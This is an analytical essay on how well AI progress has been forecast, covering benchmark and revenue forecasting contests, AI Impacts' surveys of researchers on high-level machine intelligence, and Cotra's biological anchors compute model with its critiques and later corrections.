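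On Cybench, several people who explained low forecasts wrote that the tasks were hard but did not extend the existing trend. Many revenue forecasters did extend the trend, assuming that revenue would double or triple each year. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Extending the trend avoided the Cybench group's error but could not predict that growth was about to speed up.

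Respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified partly because they expected scores to rise quickly until the benchmark was nearly saturated, as often happens. Epoch AI finds this reasoning plausible and isn't sure why it failed. A few people made a more avoidable error by predicting RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks, apparently without considering that limit.

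Respondents also had to guess what developers would publish. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, since strong results on cyberattacks might bring unwelcome attention. This made their forecasts too low even if they were right about the models' abilities. The same problem affects every contest that relies on published scores, and it is worse for companies' ratings of their own models, because a company can change the scale or drop a category. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in 2025, so the survey's question about it never got an answer.

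### How much one good year proves

The respondents mostly came through AI Digest's posts and newsletter, and they were not typical of AI researchers or professional forecasters. Nearly three quarters said they had worked or studied in AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. People who already expected rapid progress were likely to look accurate in a year when progress was rapid, and the survey can't show how accurate the same group would have been in a slow year.

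A July 2021 review of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, cited in an analysis by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected more progress than took place. MATH and MMLU became known as surprises partly because the forecasting errors were so large, so a forecaster who looked only at those two would overestimate how often AI progress exceeds expectations.

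The median also does not show how badly individuals misjudged their own uncertainty. About a third of the people who answered each question also gave an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These intervals contained the result 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. Everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes, so these figures do not come from independent trials, and a single unexpected year for AI sales was enough to make many people look overconfident at once.

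The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and gave a median date of 2030 for human-level machines, which "naively" suggests that the date is on track too. But its summary also reports that people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected them sooner, which is a reason to doubt that inference. Epoch AI found that those with later dates did very slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. The AI Futures Project helped to run the survey, and three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 ranked forecasters.

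Forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. As Epoch AI points out, a forecaster who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what matters can expect scores to rise quickly and human-level AI to arrive late. A year of benchmark results cannot settle that disagreement. Similarly, in FRI's tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

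*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more tournaments on what AI will achieve in the next 6 to 24 months, partly to learn which kinds of forecasters deserve more weight on distant questions. However, FRI found that giving more weight to the most accurate participants would hardly have changed the tournament's estimates of long-term risk. More tournaments would still show who is good at near-term questions. AI systems can also compete, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems.

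### Forecasts for 2026

FRI has since set up a standing panel, which avoids some of the problems of a survey open to anyone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of superforecasters, members of the public, and AI experts whom FRI selects. Because the same people answer repeatedly, FRI can track how each person's views change and eventually see who was right.

The panel's early forecasts for 2026 were too low. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

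Describing the error as four or five years of progress in a few weeks makes it sound larger than it was. A reader of FRI's article pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that could solve a fifth of all such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in six. But FRI asked for the highest score, so a lucky result counts as much as any other.

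Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

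A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days, slightly slower than METR's trend since 2019 and much slower than its trends since 2023 or 2024. If the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, the doubling time METR found for the 50% horizon since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The experts may have doubted that the recent pace would last, or not known how fast it was.

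In its November results, METR reported a 50% horizon of about a working week, which suggests that even 5.8 hours may be too low. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours, roughly twice the experts' median. The panel's median expert did not expect an 8-hour horizon at 80% success until 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. This comparison is rough because the ratio may be different on METR's new tasks.

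A forecaster who did well in one contest still made the same error in the next. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate because the recent pace might be faster. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

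AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Those forecasts are for the end of December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the medians will be as close to the actual results as they were for 2025.

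## Surveys of AI researchers on human-level machines

Contests can score forecasts of next year's benchmark results, but not yet a forecast that machines will match people at everything by 2050. For dates that far away, forecasters often cite surveys of AI researchers. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Its best-known question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to ignore whether anyone would use the machines, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

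### Who answers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. For the first round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 responded. By 2023 it was inviting authors from five conferences and a journal. For that round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), it found email addresses for about 20,000 people, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses. The survey took an estimated median of 16 minutes.

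Most of the people invited in each round did not answer. One commenter in a forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), worried that this could bias the results, and Paul Christiano asked how large the bias might be. If the 15% who responded gave an average chance of 50% for some year, and everyone else would have given 40%, the average for the whole group would be 41.5%. The whole group's 50% date would then be later than the published one.

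Grace and colleagues tried to limit self-selection by telling people only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. They also compared samples of people who did and did not respond. People in industry and those with at least 1,000 citations were underrepresented, but most such characteristics were not clearly related to the dates people gave. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so people with a strong interest in the subject did not dominate the survey.

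### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, someone might put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These were the median answers in 2023 among people who had to supply the years. The researchers then fit a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, *k* and *θ*, which gives the chance that HLMI arrives within *t* years:

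$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\, dx$$

The constant Γ(*k*) makes the total probability equal to 1. With *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9, the curve gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50, close to the three answers. However, a curve with two parameters cannot always match three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. He found that a more flexible curve hardly changed the combined result.

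The survey team combines the curves by averaging all respondents' probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. The team could not sensibly average the years instead, because some respondents answered "never", which it recorded as 100 million years. In 2023 the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years.

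The table gives the dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance of HLMI and of the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The sample sizes come from the AI Impacts page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the latest round's results from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Response rate | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
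|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts did not publish the latest round until September 2026, and its respondents had not seen GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. The series therefore doesn't show how the systems of 2025 and 2026 have changed researchers' expectations. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

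### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every round of the survey it has been at least 56 years later.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents expected full automation of occupations later than HLMI. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about the job that is hardest to automate may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also think of an occupation as more than a collection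 of tasks.

The second framing effect is easier to isolate because the outcome stays the same. AI Impacts randomly asks half the respondents for the years in which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gives the other half fixed periods and asks for the probabilities. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023:

| Outcome | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | How long until the chance is 50%? | 20 years |
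| All tasks | What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% |
| All tasks | What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% |
| All occupations | How long until the chance is 50%? | 70 years |
| All occupations | What is the chance within 50 years? | 10% |

If the wording made no difference, the second answer would be about 50%. After curve-fitting and averaging, the 50% date for HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) for people who supplied years and 2057 (34 years away) for people who supplied probabilities. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023.

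Most respondents probably did not have a firm date in mind and worked one out when they saw the question. Those who were shown periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may have taken them as a hint about what is reasonable. Grace and colleagues also asked indirectly, by having people estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Someone who thinks their area has covered a third of the distance in 10 years would, at a steady pace, expect to wait another 20. The median wait by this method was 19 years, close to the 24 from asking about HLMI directly but far from the 93 for all occupations.

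Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts used both wordings each time. In 2023, the longer of the two waits was 34 years, still shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. Researchers from the two original conferences and from the venues added in 2023 gave similar answers, so the larger sample does not explain the shift. But between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for automating all occupations moved later by 28 years, while the date for HLMI barely changed.

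### Milestones that have begun to come due

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. This definition makes it easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early, because a system that does the task proves it feasible, while the lack of one may only mean that no laboratory has tried.

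Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments or fine-tune a language model without further human help. Both are probably feasible already, since recent models reportedly complete about half of the METR software tasks that would take a person a working week. The forecasts seem reasonable but perhaps a little cautious.

The forecasts for mathematics look much too late. VentureBeat reports that respondents expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals in 22 years, or about 2045, and to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years, or about 2050. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs that software can check, but OpenAI warned that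 the others could contain errors. The theorem milestone also requires a system to choose what to prove, and to do so routinely without help. If much of this work holds up, the forecasts will probably have been wrong by about two decades.

The respondents may also have been wrong about the order in which AI would reach these milestones. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel around 2030, as The Decoder reports, at least 15 years before either achievement in mathematics. A year earlier, the estimate for the novel had been around 2038.

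Respondents expected it to take more than ten years for AI to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from human projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often agents would succeed, but they give no reason to think the forecast date was far too late.

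The near-term forecasts changed much less than the distant ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. Some of this difference is to be expected, because most of the tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away. But respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of 18 tasks, even though they expected HLMI 14 years sooner.

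### Whether expertise helps

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably, and they resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they made the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect experts to do poorly, because people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI decades ahead gets no such feedback.

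Critics of the surveys still use this argument. Breezy Scroll quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, who cites a 2012 study, apparently this one, as finding experts no more accurate than the public. That slightly overstates the finding, because many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. The study's predictions also came from people who had chosen to publish them, whereas AI Impacts surveys a broad group of researchers, most of whom have no public position to defend.

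The 2023 and 2024 surveys put HLMI 24 and 18 years away, suspiciously close to the conventional answer of "about 20 years". If researchers always gave that answer, the predicted wait would stay constant, but it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Researchers may have been responding to real progress, or they may have drifted towards the conventional answer. If a survey in 2032 still puts HLMI about 18 years away, the second explanation will be much more plausible.

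In the 2023 survey, neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the dates respondents gave, but the region where they had studied did. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that those at a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom relied heavily on people who attended such meetings. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), while only 29 were among the most cited AI researchers.

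Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that small changes in a definition can change the predicted date a lot. Their median respondent expected that in 25 years AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that in 50 years it would be able to automate 99%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

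The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gives an 80% chance but expects it in 2047.

These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. For a forecaster who holds all of the median expert's views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. On a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, that happens in about 2057 or 2058, some 15 years after AI Impacts' latest date for HLMI.

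FRI's later date is surprising because HLMI is more demanding in several ways. HLMI covers every task, including physical work, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. FRI's definition is stricter in other ways, since the system must outperform excellent professionals and be on sale, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. FRI's panel also includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and it had seen more than a year of further progress. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two dates whether experts' forecasts have moved earlier or later since 2024.

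FRI's repeated surveys of the same people are a better guide to how much opinions change. In 2025 and 2026, it asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, experts raised their ratings by an average of 0.20 levels and superforecasters by 0.39. About three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer. Their views on impact were fairly stable when the wording stayed the same, though one level is a large step on this scale.

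An October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), used a looser definition and got very different answers. It asked 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is too small to represent the field, but at least some of the disagreement about dates is clearly disagreement about what would count as AGI.

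### What the average hides

These surveys are most useful for showing how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and found that the field as a whole neither expects human-level AI very soon nor dismisses the idea, though someone who follows only a few famous scientists could easily conclude either. A quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The answers about occupations alone formed two large clusters for both 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and the other near 100%.

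An average describes such a group badly. If five people give chances of 0%, 5%, 10%, 85% and 100%, the mean is 40%, though nobody gave an answer near it, and the median is 10%. Adamczewski used medians for his combined estimate, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He had very little confidence that medians were better than means, but the choice greatly affects the dates. With means, the chance of automating all occupations does not reach 80% until 2843, because the people who consider it very unlikely keep the mean low.

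One argument for using the dates is that the average of many poor guesses is often quite accurate. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility, and they still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess. But averaging only cancels errors when some guesses are too early and others too late. If asking for probabilities makes nearly everyone give a later date, a larger sample will produce a more precise average with the same bias. The 2023 round had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, which narrowed the uncertainty about the average but did not bring individual opinions any closer together.

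Experts still disagree widely even on a specific question with a nearer date. In a 2025 survey of FRI's panel, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. For a short summary of the AI Impacts results, Adamczewski recommends giving a range and saying that researchers think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

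## Dating advanced AI from the computing power of the brain

Surveys rarely show how researchers arrived at their dates. With a calculation, readers can change each assumption and see how the date changes. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known calculation of this kind. TAI means transformative AI, roughly a system that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra used the human brain and its evolution as reference points ("anchors") to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, then forecast when a developer could afford that much.

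### Six estimates of the training compute

A human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra took the brain's computation to be about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. She guessed that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Her adviser Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

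For three of her six estimates she imagined a very large neural network of the kind that existed in 2020, and multiplied three quantities:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the model's computation per second of experience. *H*, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience make up one training example. An example may last a second if the model is learning to predict the next word, but a year if nobody can judge its decisions sooner. The last term is the number of examples, which grows with the number of parameters *P* at a rate she estimated from existing models. If a typical example lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, and the model needs about 10<sup>14</sup> of them, the total is

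$$10^{16} \times (3.2 \times 10^{4}) \times 10^{14} \approx 3 \times 10^{34} \text{ FLOP}$$

Her lifetime estimate starts from the computation one brain does between birth and age 32. That is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes.

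The evolution estimate covers all animal brains since the first neurons. Most of those animals were tiny, so it uses figures for nematode worms. About 10<sup>21</sup> of them alive at any time, each doing 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, gives a total of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. The genome estimate assumes a model that does as much computation as the others but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

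| Estimate | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one human's learning | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of about 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of about 8.8 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
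| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution estimate | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements. She gave the lifetime estimate little weight because companies could already have afforded a training run nearly that large in 2020, and none had built anything transformative. For the same reason, she ruled out requirements below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10<sup>27</sup>. This raised the median of the lifetime estimate from 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup>.

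### From training compute to a date

The date also depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper, how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed, and how much someone will spend on a single training run. Cotra expected prices to halve about every 2.5 years and algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. She expected spending to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she had spent relatively little time on these three forecasts.

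A rough version of the calculation starts from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020, and aims for the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>, a gap of 11 powers of ten. Each year a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computation, each operation achieves 1.30 times as much, and the developer spends 1.41 times as much. Together these multiply effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, by about 2.4 a year. The wait is

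$$\frac{\log_{10}(10^{11})}{\log_{10}(1.32 \times 1.30 \times 1.41)} = \frac{11}{0.384} \approx 29 \text{ years}$$

That gives 2049. Cotra's full model, which combines all the estimates, gave a 50% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by about 2052, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the model's chance at 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

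If the system needs ten times as many training examples, the rough calculation gives a date only 2.6 years later. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the date by about five years, because a larger model has more parameters and also needs more examples, so the training compute changes almost a hundredfold. As long as effective compute keeps growing exponentially, a very large uncertainty in FLOP can therefore become a manageable number of years.

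### Why the estimates lie so far apart

The combined forecast of training compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, a range that would take 52 years to cross if compute grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. Cotra named the horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model might learn nearly everything it needs by predicting what comes next, with only a little practice at longer tasks. Or it might need many examples of mastering a new skill over months, an ability that natural selection had a very long time to refine.

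The mix of short and long training examples can greatly change their average length. Suppose that 80% of the examples last one second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds (32 years). By Cotra's calculation, the average example then lasts 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. In 2020 nobody had trained a model that could be used to tell which figure was closer.

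Cotra preserved this disagreement by mixing the six distributions according to their weights. The economist David Roodman criticised this "ecumenical" approach in a review quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. The Bayesian alternative treats each estimate as a separate measurement of the same quantity and gives more weight to the more precise ones. If two equally weighted estimates are 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, mixing them gives a standard deviation of 3.6 orders. The Bayesian method gives 10<sup>33</sup> with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders. The wider distribution is easier to defend here because Cotra's estimates are rival accounts of what training involves, and most of them use the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

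### Yudkowsky's objection and the case for a bound

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that one cannot infer how much computation an artificial method needs from how much the brain uses, because the amount depends on the method. Evolution found its method by selecting genomes, while researchers search for others in a completely different way, and he saw no argument that connected the two. He compared advanced AI to other inventions, where people could predict that the invention would eventually arrive but could almost never predict the date until about two years beforehand.

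Yudkowsky also pointed out that earlier forecasters had used the computation of a single brain, whereas Cotra's proposal required about ten trillion times as much. This is a strong point, since forecasters can apparently start from the same estimate of the brain's computation and reach very different forecasts by choosing different multipliers. Christiano's comparison of technologies gives only weak support for any particular multiplier, because it concerns machines that engineers had already learned to build.

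Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken an attempt to set bounds for a prediction of a specific date. Cotra did not need to assume that transformative AI would come from the methods of 2020, he argued. If those methods would work with enough compute, then such a system should be possible by the time the compute is affordable, and a better method could only make it possible sooner. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and argued that if better methods will predictably arrive first, a forecast centred on 2050 is too late and should not be anyone's best guess.

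Both arguments are sound within limits. An upper bound doesn't require the brain and the machine to work alike, but using it as the median requires a further argument that no method needing much less compute will turn up. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post with which Cotra introduced her work, a reader offers a different defence, comparing her framework to a climate model into which people can enter their own assumptions. Someone who thinks that data is the real obstacle, for example, can raise the compute requirement and slow its decline. That makes the framework useful for locating disagreements, though it doesn't show which inputs are right.

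Even the bound depends on assumptions that could be wrong. Cotra gave a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution estimate, or less, would be enough. She noted that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, used less computation than evolution performed in a second, yet was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. She also argued that researchers could improve on natural selection by using smaller populations and clearer tests of success. But her figure counts only the computation in animals' brains, not the environment they evolved in, and a critic of the estimate argued that simulating a rich enough environment could greatly increase the computation required.

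The bound is also too loose to help with near-term plans. On the evolution estimate alone, the chance of affordable compute doesn't reach 50% until about 2090. By then, hardware prices and algorithms would have reached the limits Cotra assumed, and only economic growth would make more compute affordable. The blogger nostalgebraist made a related criticism, that the whole model mostly amounted to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Almost any requirement becomes affordable after enough decades of falling prices.

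### How the inputs turned out

The first large test of the forecast was of its growth rates, which people could check before transformative AI arrived. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander uses a comparison by John Crox to find where Cotra went wrong. It also covers Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold a year, with actual computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient. Over five years, the measured rate produces about 230 times as much growth in effective compute as the forecast rate.

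Cotra and Davidson had forecast both spending and hardware prices fairly well. They had left out the lengthening of training runs, but about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from their forecasts of algorithmic progress. Alexander traces this to Cotra's main source, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 each needed in training to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

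Cotra suspected that progress on a transformative system would be slower than this, since nobody could yet measure such a system and optimise for it directly. She therefore lengthened the halving time, but warned that she had done very little research on the question. Using 16 months instead would bring the date in the rough calculation forward by about six years. Even 16 months was too long, however; later research found that the measured pace can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the large savings.

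The table repeats the rough calculation with faster growth. The target is still 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP.

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Date | Delay if the target is 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.4-fold | 2049 | 2.6 years |
| The same, with algorithms improving 3-fold | 5.6-fold | 2035 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's figures | 10.7-fold | 2031 | 1 year |

Changing the pace of algorithmic progress moves the date by 14 years, while a tenfold change in the compute requirement moves it by less than three. Cotra had concentrated on the compute requirement, which had the largest uncertainty in FLOP, but the growth rate affected the date more because it compounds every year. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had criticised Cotra for entering single values for these rates instead of ranges. That made the final forecast too confident, even though her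 estimates of the compute requirement covered 20 orders of magnitude.

According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament also differed substantially from Cotra in their predictions for hardware costs, spending and algorithms. Entering their predictions into her model led to quite different dates.

Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Davidson's version, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave 2043, or 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. Alexander notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes" and considers the repaired model a success for forecasting. This agreement is weak evidence because it compares the model with people's expectations rather than with what happened, and experts do not all share those expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert in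 2026 still expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. The growth rates have been tested, but the compute requirement will not be until somebody builds a transformative system or far exceeds the predicted compute without succeeding.

Recent models provide some indirect evidence about the horizon length. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the leading models of 2026 have about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the short-horizon estimate and less than a sixty-thousandth of the medium one. Yet the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks has reportedly reached about a working week. This suggests that skills learned from short examples carry over to long tasks better than Cotra's central estimate implied, at least in software. METR's horizon is the length of a task, whereas Cotra's is the length of a training example. Alexander treats the two as equivalent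 when he argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon estimate because models have passed tasks of a few seconds without becoming transformative.

Alexander also argues that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, because the improvement from models that reason at length before answering was too small to count as one. Still, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 because of better methods, and probably used less training compute. This fits Yudkowsky's objection, although the change was much smaller than the ones he had in mind.

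### Epoch AI's forecast without the brain

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, still extrapolated inputs but no longer used the brain as the target. According to a footnote, attempts to derive the compute needed for general intelligence from the brain or evolution had given highly variable results. Epoch AI instead asked how much compute developers would have in 2030 if existing trends continued, and what AI systems would at least be able to do with it.

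Training compute for notable models grew 4- to 5-fold a year from 2010 on. If that trend continued, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the largest in 2025. The biggest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete that run. Unlike Cotra's effective compute, the 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP estimate does not include gains from better algorithms. A forecaster in 2020 who simply extended the trend would have predicted the size of the largest run of 2024 fairly accurately.

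Epoch AI then checked whether anything would stop the trend before 2030, and was most uncertain about investment. A cluster for the largest run would cost around $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP is not directly comparable, because it applied to the cost of a single run and a developer can use a cluster for many runs. Epoch AI expected investors to pay if AI companies' revenue kept tripling each year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The leading companies' combined revenue grew faster than that in 2025, increasing 4.7-fold by Todd's calculation.

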